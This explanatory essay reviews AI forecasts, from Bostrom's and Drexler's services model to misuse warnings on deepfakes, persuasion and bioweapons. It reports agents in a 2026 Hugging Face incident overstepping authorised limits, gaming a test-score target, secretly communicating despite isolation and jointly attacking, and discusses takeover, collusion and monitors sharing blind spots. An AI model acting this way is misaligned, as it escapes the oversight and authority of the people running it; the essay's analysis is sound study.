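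Early writers predicted the general pattern of the HuggingFace hack, in which agents used unauthorised means to pursue a badly chosen target. They deserve credit for this, since many critics thought the idea absurd. But Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, goes too far in calling the incident "exactly what has been predicted", and on more levels than he had thought possible. The target was a test score, and there is no sign that the agents had any long-term plan for the world. Cotra, who had studied the evidence closely, judged that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, but nobody has a way to measure that distance.

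The findings about motive are also less certain than the counts. The investigators did not have time to read all the material themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught one. METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, which might show whether developers had accidentally rewarded this behaviour. If they had, better training could fix much of it, but Bostrom's more general argument becomes more plausible if the behaviour appears under many kinds of training.

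### How developers have responded

In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. This is more evidence that a model that understands its instructions may still not follow them. It is also some evidence against the bleakest forecasts, because the company found the problem in testing and held back a valuable product.

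In 2025 Anthropic judged that there was a very low, but not completely negligible, risk that its Claude Opus 4 model would act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a catastrophe. That rating is consistent with many smaller incidents, because a model can cheat on tests without being able or inclined to cause a disaster. However, Anthropic was assessing its own product, and a rating for one model is weak evidence about more capable successors.

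Current models are helpful and polite most of the time, and forecasters disagree about how reassuring that is. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that this was one of the main disagreements between Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil in November. They also disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people when the AIs are far more numerous and capable. Today's good behaviour is evidence about systems that people can still correct. It would be stronger evidence about later systems if researchers knew why current models behave well.

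### Bostrom's later views

Bostrom told Alex in 2014 that giving a machine the right motivation was an unsolved problem that looked really difficult. In *L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années*, a 2026 interview with the Swiss news site Watson, he said that alignment was still far from solved and that the risk remained considerable. But he also said that things had gone better than one might have feared, because systems close to human level already speak naturally and understand our concepts. He thinks gradual progress has helped too, since people take the danger more seriously when they can watch AI improve each year.

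The larger change is that, in his 2026 paper on the best time to develop superintelligence, he asks only about the interests of people alive today. According to Exame's *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026), he rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and prefers one with risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He assumes that an aligned superintelligence could cut everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which would give an average lifespan of about 1,400 years.

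On that assumption, building superintelligence raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%. As a rough calculation, if the average person has 40 years left and would have 1,400 with aligned superintelligence, life expectancy is the same either way when the chance of survival is 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 3%. The 97% is the break-even risk, not Bostrom's estimate of the actual risk.

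The same reasoning can favour waiting. Suppose 1% of people die each year, and an extra year of safety work would raise the chance of surviving superintelligence from 80% to 82%. With the delay, someone alive now would have about an 81% chance of benefiting (0.99 × 0.82), slightly better than the 80% chance without it. Bostrom's paper is mostly about this kind of timing, and he does not recommend launching superintelligence immediately.

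The result depends heavily on leaving out future generations. When a Wired interviewer objected that extinction would also prevent future births, Bostrom answered that he had been very concerned with that but was asking a different question here, according to Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*. If future lives also count, the loss from extinction is far greater than 40 years for each person now alive, and the acceptable risk falls sharply.

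Exame's description of Bostrom as moving in the opposite direction is therefore misleading. He now calls himself a "fretful optimist" and has been irritated by some of Yudkowsky's arguments, but he was hopeful about advanced technology long before he wrote *Superintelligence*. Ough notes that in 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which promoted the radical improvement of human beings. He has clearly revised only his view of how fast AI is advancing. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) reports that he told the London Standard in 2025 that "it's all happening now" and that the speed of recent progress had impressed him.

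### The book after ten years

Alex republished the 2014 profile a decade later and found that Bostrom's warnings had held up well, though they had once seemed slightly implausible. The profile had put human-level AI 50 to 60 years away, and by the time it was republished some leaders of the field expected it in five or six. The profile's figure exaggerates this change, because the median answers in Bostrom's own survey of experts at the time were only about 26 to 36 years away. Alex also noted that Bostrom's book had a lot about how AI might conquer humanity and very little about lost jobs and other near-term disruption.

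Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* is much more critical, although it credits the book with getting people to take AI safety seriously. Its main complaint is that Bostrom treats software as if it had human desires. It argues that programmers have to put goals into code and that the code itself doesn't seek anything. The reviewer called ChatGPT a "zombie librarian", useful but not an existential threat. That was a reasonable description of a chatbot in 2024, but by 2026 agents were pursuing targets through long chains of steps that no programmer had written. The review also admits that Bostrom's argument doesn't require a machine to have feelings.

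The review also misdescribes the orthogonality thesis, taking "orthogonal" to mean that a superintelligence's goals would conflict with ours. Bostrom claimed only that intelligence doesn't determine goals, so a superintelligence could have good ones. The reviewer is more convincing in saying that a great many things have to go wrong for the book's scenario to end in catastrophe. Bostrom gave a plausible account of how each could happen, but it can still be improbable that they all would.

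Other critics say the book has aged badly because it assumed that programmers would write an AI's values by hand, whereas modern systems learn them from human data. This criticism is only partly fair, because Bostrom also discussed ways for an AI to learn values. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, who had both spent time at his institute, later helped create a method in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people rate highly. Ough says this method underlies every major language model. It has worked far better than the book's examples would suggest, but it trains a model to win people's approval, which a model can sometimes get without doing what they want.

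## Superintelligence as a collection of services

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both imagined superintelligence as a single system pursuing a goal. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, thought this picture had misled people about both the danger and the possible remedies. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that many task-focused systems could together do anything a single superintelligent system could do, a model he called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). He developed it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom also worked.

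### How the argument works

A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task done for a client, which may be a person or another program. Translating a document is a service, and so is designing a better translation program.

Drexler started from an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". It can mean the ability to learn, as when people call a child intelligent, or the ability to do things already learned, as when they call an expert intelligent. The two usually go together in people, but AI developers can separate them by training a system and then releasing a fixed version that no longer learns. The fixed version can still be useful, just as a brilliant scientist could still solve hard problems after taking a drug that blocked the formation of long-term memories.

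Drexler used self-driving cars to show the advantage of separating training from use. The manufacturer collects data from the whole fleet, trains better software centrally, tests it and sends it to every car. A thousand cars gather experience a thousand times as fast as one, and they share the cost of training. A car that learned only from its own driving couldn't compete, so he saw little reason for a system to rewrite itself while in use.

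He then applied the idea to AI research, which consists of tasks such as designing training methods, building benchmarks and testing new systems. If AI can gradually automate human tasks, it can gradually automate these too. By 2017 programs were already searching for better neural network designs, although people still had to decide where the programs should look. As AI took over more of the work, each improvement could speed up the next. The result would be an intelligence explosion across a whole research process, and no single AI would have to modify itself. In a review of the report, Shah (2019) noted that on this model the explosion could come before anyone built a general agent.

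Developing new services is also a service, so a collection of systems that could build a new system for any task would be general as a whole, even if every part were specialised. In the workshop slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) wrote that the "C" in CAIS, for "comprehensive", has the same role as the "G" in AGI, for "general".

This led to Drexler's most disputed conclusion, that general agents would offer little extra value. Others had argued that such agents were almost unavoidable because self-improving AI would tend to turn into one. Drexler answered that research could improve AI without an agent. To the argument that an agent could do things nothing else could, he answered that services would already cover every task. He thought combining all those abilities in one self-modifying system would be harder and more dangerous than offering them as separate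 services.

Translation illustrates why Drexler thought services would be safer. Scott Alexander's *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence* imagines a superintelligent Google Translate that handles hundreds of languages and difficult puns but is still only a translation app. Although it might need to know a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology, each job ends when the translation is finished, and a developer who optimised the program for quality and cost would discourage it from spending computation on anything else. In Drexler's phrase, such components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". He answered the argument from instrumental convergence in the same way, since a system whose goal ends with the task has little reason to gather resources for the future.

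Translation is a favourable example because each job is short and produces only text. An AI that manages a research programme for a year has many more uses for money, computing power and influence. Drexler expected developers to divide large jobs into smaller ones and people to choose between the plans that AI suggested. The safety argument depends heavily on that division, which may also be the part of his proposal to which customers have the most reason to want an alternative.

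### Predictions and recommendations

Drexler called his model mostly descriptive and partly prescriptive. He claimed that AI development already works by producing services, that this can lead all the way to superintelligent ability, and that there will be little practical reason to build general agents. He recommended keeping development separate from use, building large systems from parts that people can test individually, and having independent systems criticise each other's proposals. He also wanted people to keep making strategic decisions themselves. He thought they would want to, because speed matters less in strategy than in tactics and people have time to consider advice.

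Drexler's recommendations could be good even if his predictions are wrong. But he considered it fortunate that the two matched, because developers will adopt a safety measure more readily if it fits what they are already doing. If customers want general agents, following his advice means giving up sales, which companies under competitive pressure are less likely to do.

In 2019 he wrote that advanced services would make general agents easier to build and that, since so many people wanted to build one, somebody probably would "unless actively prevented". He also warned that services could help criminals, and that several services working together might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He considered agents told to make as much money as possible a particularly difficult problem. His hope depended on superintelligent services coming first, because people could then use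 them for security and to keep later agents under control.

Early readers were interested but cautious. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), someone who had discussed the model with Drexler several times called the ideas important but was sceptical about many of his conclusions. In a discussion of Shah's review, one supporter thought CAIS more likely than any other single scenario, because it extended existing trends, but not more likely than all the others combined. The supporter said the model would fail if researchers found one learning algorithm that worked for everything, because services wouldn't yet have captured the economic benefits and somebody would therefore use the algorithm to build a general agent. OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report came out.

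### Drexler's self-assessment in 2023

In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, Drexler commented on most of the report, section by section. He concluded that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated".

| Claim in 2019 | Comment in 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI can speed up AI research without any system modifying itself | Developers were using language models to produce training data and feedback for other models | Kept |
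| Developers can separate learning from use | Language models made this clearer, because they learn a great deal without acting | Kept |
| AI can learn to predict what people approve of | "This has happened" | Kept |
| Services are a better way to think about advanced AI than a single agent | One general model can still fill many focused roles | Kept |
| Superintelligent systems need not behave like agents with goals | Still true, but a language model could act out the part of a dangerous agent | Weakened |
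| A general agent would be much more complicated to build than a set of services | A single model can have very broad abilities, which undercuts the argument significantly but not decisively | Weakened |
| There is little reason to build general agents | They still add little value, but they look easier to build than he had thought, and somebody will probably build them | Weakened |
| Specialised systems will provide specialised services | One general technology translates, converses, answers medical questions and writes code | Reversed |

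The last concession on agents is smaller than it looks, because he had already written in 2019 that somebody would probably build them unless people prevented it. He mainly changed his view of how hard they would be to build. In his original account, people would have superintelligent services before they had to deal with superintelligent agents. If general agents are easy to build from the same models that provide the services, both could arrive at about the same time, and the services meant to provide security might not be ready.

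Drexler was assessing his own claims, and the ones he kept are mostly abstract and so hard to get wrong. "AI systems provide services" would be true of almost any useful product. The claim about specialised systems was more concrete, and it failed. His success on automated research is more impressive, because Yudkowsky had expected a single AI to improve itself. Companies now use each model to help build the next one, then test and release it as a separate product, much as Drexler described. But he expected separate specialised tools to do the research, whereas at Anthropic a general model leads about a quarter of it, by the company's own ratings.

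### Barnett's revision

Matthew Barnett made a similar diagnosis in 2023. He still agreed with many parts of the report, but thought it had missed *foundation models*, large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. He had taken from it the impression that companies would train a new model from scratch for each task, starting with the tasks that were cheapest to automate, and that automation would spread slowly through the economy. He acknowledged that Drexler may not have meant this.

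One reader thought people had misread the report by mistaking a system's narrow goals for narrow knowledge. The correction is fair, since Drexler had explicitly said that a task-focused system could know a great deal. But Barnett's reading also had some basis, because Drexler said he had envisioned specialised systems.

Barnett illustrated the difference with invented costs. If automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, ten tasks cost $10 trillion, and companies will automate them one at a time as they can afford to. If instead a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten cost only $1.009 trillion. Companies would then go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost everything.

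The speed of the transition from a model that can automate a few valuable tasks to one that can automate nearly all of them depends on how much more computation the second model needs. Barnett guessed five to ten orders of magnitude. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rate for effective computation, that would take roughly five to ten years. This is much faster than the gradual spread over decades that he had associated with CAIS, but much slower than Yudkowsky's weeks or hours. Barnett still expected nothing like the classic "foom".

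Foundation models also affect who controls AI. Only a few companies can pay for the largest training runs, so Barnett expected a concentrated industry. He called this an update to Drexler's model rather than a contradiction, because Drexler had written that automated research was compatible with either strong or weak centralisation. One reader remembered Drexler saying he could easily imagine the whole collection of services on one floor of DeepMind's building.

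Drexler's recommendations face a bigger problem because most AI products are now built on the same few models. He wanted independent systems to check each other. If three checkers each miss 10% of dangerous plans, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.1% of dangerous plans get past all three. If all three are versions of one model, they may all miss the same 10%. Barnett thought central control might roughly make up for this, because a few developers are easier to supervise than thousands. Another reader recommended having models from different companies check each other's work. METR did nearly the opposite in 2026, when it used one of the models behind the Hugging Face attack to help investigate that attack.

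Barnett still expected some specialisation, because general models cost more to run. A company might want the most general model to do a chief executive's job but would have no reason to pay for all that ability in a translator. It could instead adapt the general model to translation and shrink it to make it cheaper to run.

### One system or many

Barnett also credited Drexler with predicting that there would be millions of AIs rather than one huge system acting as a unified entity. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the opposite was happening. He agreed that there were millions of copies of GPT-4, but said nobody had ever disputed that AI could be copied. He argued that there were only a handful of AIs in the sense that mattered, because three big companies had three big foundation models.

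Kokotajlo pointed out that the copies were identical, knew the same things and received the same upgrades. They had mostly the same values, and he saw nothing that would set them against each other. If a system like that ever tried to take over the world, it would act as one, however many copies were running. He thought Yudkowsky's picture from 2017 had held up better than Drexler's. (He did give Drexler significant credit for a different forecast, saying that Drexler had for many years put the singularity in 2026.)

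Barnett answered that GPT-4 didn't plot or coordinate with its other copies to achieve long-term goals, and that it was a bounded service, as Drexler had described. Its values depended partly on its instructions, and nobody had yet watched large groups of copies work together, so it was too early to rule out factions among them. He also compared general models with human assistants. Most people can do many kinds of work, but the economy still divides work into separate jobs.

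Part of this dispute was over the meaning of "unified entity". Barnett said he meant something whose parts act together, as the billions of neurons in a human brain do. Kokotajlo thought Barnett had retreated to this meaning from a more interesting one, which concerned whether the AIs would have different values and interests. Four tests cover most of their disagreement.

| Test | More like one system if | More like many systems if |
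|---|---|---|
| Shared values | copies want the same things whatever their instructions | their aims depend mainly on who is using them |
| Shared memory | what one copy learns soon reaches the others | each copy knows only about its own work |
| Modularity | one general model does every part of the work | separate parts do different jobs, and people can test or replace each one |
| Internal conflict | copies cooperate even when their users' interests clash | copies work against each other on behalf of different users |

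The tests can give different results. The cars in Drexler's fleet share memory, because each car receives software trained on the experience of all the others, but they drive to different places for different owners. His report therefore described many copies of a centrally trained system, and Kokotajlo was wrong if he thought identical copies alone contradicted it. Identical copies do make it harder to get the diverse, independent checkers Drexler hoped for.

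### The tests in 2026

Barnett and Kokotajlo discussed making bets and revisiting the question in two years. By 2026, companies were selling agents that work on long tasks, and developers were running more than a thousand at once. The July attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of a large group of agents acting together, though it happened during one company's test and may not be typical.

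On shared values, the case mostly supports Kokotajlo. More than half of the agents joined an attack that nobody had told them to carry out. The rest did not, but that is weak evidence that their values differed, since some may have been busy or may never have heard about the attack. The agents also had similar assignments, so their agreement may have come from their instructions more than from anything built into the models. Kokotajlo had predicted in 2023 that values would increasingly come from training, but this incident doesn't show whether training or instructions mattered more.

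The evidence on memory is mixed. The agents had learned the same things in training, but they didn't automatically know what the others were doing and had to tell each other through the unauthorised message board. In 2023 Drexler wrote that communication between models and lasting memory were "strictly optional", which is true in principle. But OpenAI meant to keep these agents isolated, and they found a way to communicate anyway. His claim that people can readily prevent collusion assumed diverse systems that don't remember earlier dealings with each other. The test didn't meet those conditions, so the incident is stronger evidence that the conditions are hard to maintain than that they would fail to prevent collusion.

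Kokotajlo was closer to right about modularity. He had said that a world with millions of different versions of the largest models, owned by different companies, was not on the horizon, and the leading companies sell one general model for a wide range of work. But the start-up Noeri says that a small model directing other models and tools can outperform the leading models at a fraction of the cost. That would be very close to Drexler's design, though this is the company's claim about its own work.

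No one has reported rival factions among the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and some gave up their own chances of success to help the group. But the attack was a poor test of conflict among agents, because no two of them worked for clients with opposing interests. A better test would be a negotiation in which two companies use the same model and each agent knows something the other side would pay to learn. If the agents kept their clients' secrets and bargained hard, Barnett's comparison with human workers would be much more convincing.

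Conflict may be easier to find on the open internet, where many people with different interests use AI. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, predicts a "predator-prey ecology" of people, agents and programs that collect data, in which some people deliberately make the environment hostile to certain machines. That ecology looks more like many systems than one. But most of the conflict Clark describes is between owners, and if the agents ever had aims of their own, identical models might cooperate even when their owners were in conflict.

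### Why Drexler still prefers services

Drexler has since written 27 articles over two years on what he calls a hypercapable world. In his synthesis of them, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he writes that "intelligence is a resource, not an entity". He argues that people can direct superintelligent abilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas. For example, one system might propose several plans, others might look for faults in them, and a person might choose which to carry out. In his article series *AI Prospects*, he also argues that people will need advanced AI to make AI safe but won't have to trust it.

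Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, also reject the idea of a single dominant mind, calling it "almost certainly wrong". They expect intelligence to grow through many interacting minds, including human ones, if AI follows the pattern of earlier evolutionary transitions, but it is far from certain that it will. Their view supports Drexler's claim that there will be many systems, but not his claim that these will be services without agendas of their own, because a society of AI agents could be full of agents with their own agendas.

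The services view has lasted partly because it is more a way of organising AI than a forecast, so a company could adopt structured workflows whatever its rivals were building. The view is also very hard to refute. In 2019 Drexler wrote that useful general agents "fall within the scope" of comprehensive services, so a company could sell millions of agents without contradicting him. His claim that people would have little reason to build open-ended agents is much easier to test.

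Readers of *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a guide by a long-time admirer, have raised similar problems. An automatically generated summary lists questions that Drexler leaves underexplored, including when people might still want agents and how a hypercapable world could fail. One reader complained that Drexler's recent work relies on big, vague metaphors and doesn't explain how anything would work. That criticism is too harsh for the 2019 report, which is quite specific about training, testing and the division of tasks.

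### Inertia or demand

In 2023 Drexler said he knew of "no persuasive argument for the superior value" of powerful, unitary agents. He attributed the interest in them to intellectual and institutional inertia, a tendency to think of AI in human terms, and bragging rights. His explanation has some merit. Researchers were trying to build a general artificial mind long before anyone had customers for one, and several companies had made building one their official goal while warning that it could be catastrophic.

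But customers have a practical reason to want agents, because supervision takes time. Suppose an AI service stops for approval after every ten-minute step of an eight-hour job. The user has to respond 48 times, which takes four hours if each check takes five minutes. An agent that reports only at the end takes five minutes of the user's time. A company that follows Drexler's advice strictly gives up most of that saving, unless other AI systems do the checking.

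One of Drexler's critics described a more troubling demand for agents. Even if services can do everything the productive economy needs, some people simply want more money, and an agent they could tell to earn it by any means, with almost no supervision, would be extremely valuable to them. Another reader replied that if everyone had such an agent, the agents would compete away the easy profits and end up putting the money in index funds. This is a reasonable argument about average profits, but it doesn't show that people would stop trying, and an agent can commit fraud even if it fails to get rich.

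The question of who would decide what to automate raises the same problem. One reader of Barnett's essay gave three possible answers. If an AI decides, the result is hard to distinguish from rule by a general agent. If the AI company decides, it needs products for thousands of uses. If the customers decide, many of them will set up general models to act on their own, as people were already doing with GPT-4. By 2026, AI companies were selling agents designed to work this way.

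Drexler therefore seems to have underestimated how much people would pay to delegate. His critics may overestimate how often delegation requires an open-ended goal. Most people who use a coding agent want it to finish a program, and Drexler's model has always included agents for limited tasks like that. Sales of such agents are evidence against the idea that inertia explains everything, but they don't show much demand for a single agent that runs indefinitely on its own.

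The Hugging Face incident is a more serious problem for Drexler's argument, because those agents did have the limited task of taking a test. Drexler had said that a limited task would discourage such behaviour if developers also penalised a system for using extra resources and for causing effects outside the task. OpenAI evidently had no penalty strong enough to stop these agents. A task with a clear end was not enough to make them safe, though his argument may still be right about systems that meet his condition.

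In 2023 Drexler expected the main threat to come from people who misuse AI through irresponsibility, malice or a desire for power, and he thought collections of services would fail in milder ways than a single agent. The attack on Hugging Face, the best-documented large failure so far, doesn't fit that forecast well, because nobody ordered it. But it is only one case, and it tells us little about how much deliberate harm people will do with AI.

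## Warnings about misuse, from GPT-2 to biological weapons

AI adds to deliberate harm only if a model is capable of helping, someone who wants to do harm has access to it, and there is demand, meaning that person has a reason to use the model instead of the methods they already have. A warning about misuse can be wrong about capability, access or demand, or only about the date.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It could continue almost any opening text for several paragraphs, but on familiar topics only about half its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". These included misleading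 news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam.

OpenAI called its decision "an experiment" and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". The phrase "too dangerous to release" isn't in the announcement, though many people remember it as making that claim about GPT-2. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and it wanted to give people more time to discuss how to publish such systems. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that most academic language researchers had reacted badly and accused the company of seeking media hype.

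OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. It published a version with about 120 million parameters immediately, one with about 350 million in May and one with 774 million in August. OpenAI said in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that it planned to release the full model within a few months unless a partner's research or actual misuse gave it a reason not to.

OpenAI released the full model in November and published the findings in *GPT-2 1.5B release*. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The medium-sized model scored 6.07, the next size up 6.72 and the full model 6.91, and OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. Another group had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of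 using it for spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords).

OpenAI had also built a program that detected about 95% of GPT-2's output, but thought the program was not accurate enough to use alone. For example, if 100 out of 10,000 posts were machine-written and the program also wrongly flagged 5% of the human ones, it would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones.

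The November finding suggests there was little demand in 2019 for GPT-2 as a tool for deception. It is weaker evidence about the full model, which the public didn't have during those nine months. People have since used better models for everything on OpenAI's list, so the warning was early about demand but roughly right about how the technology would develop. The warning was also precautionary, and OpenAI dropped the restriction when evidence of misuse didn't appear.

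### The elections of 2024

A much bolder warning came in December 2023, when the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told the Associated Press, in an article carried by Fortune (2023), "I expect a tsunami of misinformation". He was thinking of *deepfakes*, AI-generated images, videos or recordings of things that never happened, such as President Biden being rushed to hospital. Etzioni said he couldn't prove it and hoped to be wrong, but was "completely terrified". The Information reported that Eric Schmidt, a former chair of Google, had said the 2024 elections were "going to be a mess".

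They had some grounds for concern. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, social media users shared fake recordings of a candidate discussing how to rig the vote, even as fact-checkers identified them as false. But most of these warnings were about the amount of fake material, and few people predicted that it would decide an election. PBS's *AI-generated disinformation poses threat of misleading voters in 2024 election* (2023) described fakes good enough to "perhaps sway an election".

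Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, disagreed, also in Fortune (April 2023). He said people had written so much misinformation in earlier elections that AI might make no noticeable difference. He didn't expect video deepfakes to be good enough to play a big role in 2024, but he worried about a cloned voice appearing at a key moment.

That was a good forecast. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received a phone call that used a copy of Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that the recording took 20 minutes and $1 to make. The consultant who ordered it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. The call stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

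Several groups counted the cases. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every use of AI in WIRED magazine's database on 2024 elections worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Of the remaining cases, four were financial scams and 35 were attempts at political deception.

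| Elections | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, 2024 | Uses of AI in WIRED's database | 78, including 35 political deceptions |
| Worldwide, from September 2023 | Deepfakes on a list kept by the German Marshall Fund | 133 |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes | 16 |
| European Union and France, 2024 | Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes | 11 |
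| United States, 2024 | Misleading content made without AI, compared with AI-generated content | 7 to 1 |

The British and European counts come from the Alan Turing Institute, as reported in Biometric Update's *Turing research discounts deepfake influence on elections as govts ramp up regulation*. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, the institute later found far more viral AI disinformation in the American campaign, though still a moderate amount.

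These counts are probably too low, because journalists and researchers can record only the fakes they notice, and they would miss most private messages and most AI-written text. Kapoor and Narayanan found their total surprisingly small and accepted that the database might have many gaps. The ratio of 7 to 1 is somewhat better evidence, because researchers would also have missed many of the fakes made without AI.

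It is harder to establish whether the fakes changed any votes. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute told the British Parliament in January 2025 that his team had found no conclusive evidence of a meaningful effect on any 2024 election result (*Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*). Politicians and influencers had spread far more misleading material without AI, and the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. Carr and Köhler (2024) also concluded in *AI-pocalypse Now* that AI campaigns had been rarer and less effective than people expected. Nobody can rerun an election without the fakes, so a small effect in a close race can't be ruled out.

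The headline forecasts had largely missed some of the kinds of harm that occurred. Stockwell describes deepfake pornography of female politicians, which could discourage women from standing for office. He also describes how fear of fakes led people to wrongly accuse a British candidate of being AI-generated and then abuse the candidate online.

### Why people didn't use deepfakes more

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the forecasts failed because forecasters misjudged demand. In their account, people look for claims that fit what they already believe and are satisfied with crude fakes, so additional fakes mostly compete for the same audience. Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated that imitating each deceptive item in the database without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

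*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation, based on the people who make the content. Influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, because hidden deception could damage their reputations or result in legal action. If audiences already have all the misinformation they want, better fakes will change little in later elections, but if fear of the consequences restrains creators, weaker enforcement could lead to much more deception.

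By April 2026 deepfakes had become common in American politics, according to The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026), and most state laws on them required only disclosure. Etzioni's forecast of the number of deepfakes may therefore have been a couple of years early. The larger effects that people feared have still not occurred, including the divided internet that Kokotajlo predicted for 2026.

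### AI against expert persuaders

Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that it would be extremely hard to make people believe false information from the other side, with or without AI. They were discussing fake media, but a chatbot can answer a person's objections one by one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in 18,978 conversations.

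In the main experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with an AI model or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something neutral. Human persuaders who were ordinary members of the public could earn a £10 bonus, while the other human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

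| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

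The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up.

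AI was also better than professional canvassers at persuading people to donate money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, while one with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

However, most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The donation experiment also had no detectable effect on a new decision made about four and a half months later.

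These results suggest that AI can change opponents' minds. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. But the participants had signed up for a paid study, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A campaign would have to find voters willing to talk to a chatbot for that long, preferably shortly before they voted.

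The results also show a gap in the argument that deception was already cheap. One fake image or recording costs a few hundred dollars, but holding 100,000 conversations of 14 minutes each takes over 23,000 hours of work. That would cost £280,000 at the £12 an hour that the study paid ordinary people, and about £3.3 million at the canvassers' rate. AI removes most of that cost, so the record of 2024, when nearly all the known cases were images, videos and recordings, is weak evidence about campaigns built on conversation.

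### Biological weapons

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a US Senate committee that, extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw "a substantial risk" that AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" for making biological weapons and enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. He did not say that anyone would use this ability.

Experts expected some of the relevant abilities to arrive much later than they apparently did. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most said after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model appears to have reached that level by April 2025, before the institute published the forecasts.

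The same experts had also estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the virologists. With better safeguards on AI models and on companies that sell synthetic DNA, they put it at 0.4%. A year without an epidemic provides little evidence about which estimate is right.

AI companies had to act before anyone could settle the matter. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological misuse, and in July OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as "High" risk in biology, a step that most respondents to the AI Digest survey had not expected. Both companies called this a precaution. They had not shown that their models could help a novice cause severe harm, but they could no longer confidently rule it out. Their decisions depended on how much doubt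 they would tolerate, so a later finding that the models gave little help wouldn't prove those decisions wrong.

The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial that the research group Active Site published in February 2026. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic code. Half could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and the other half could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

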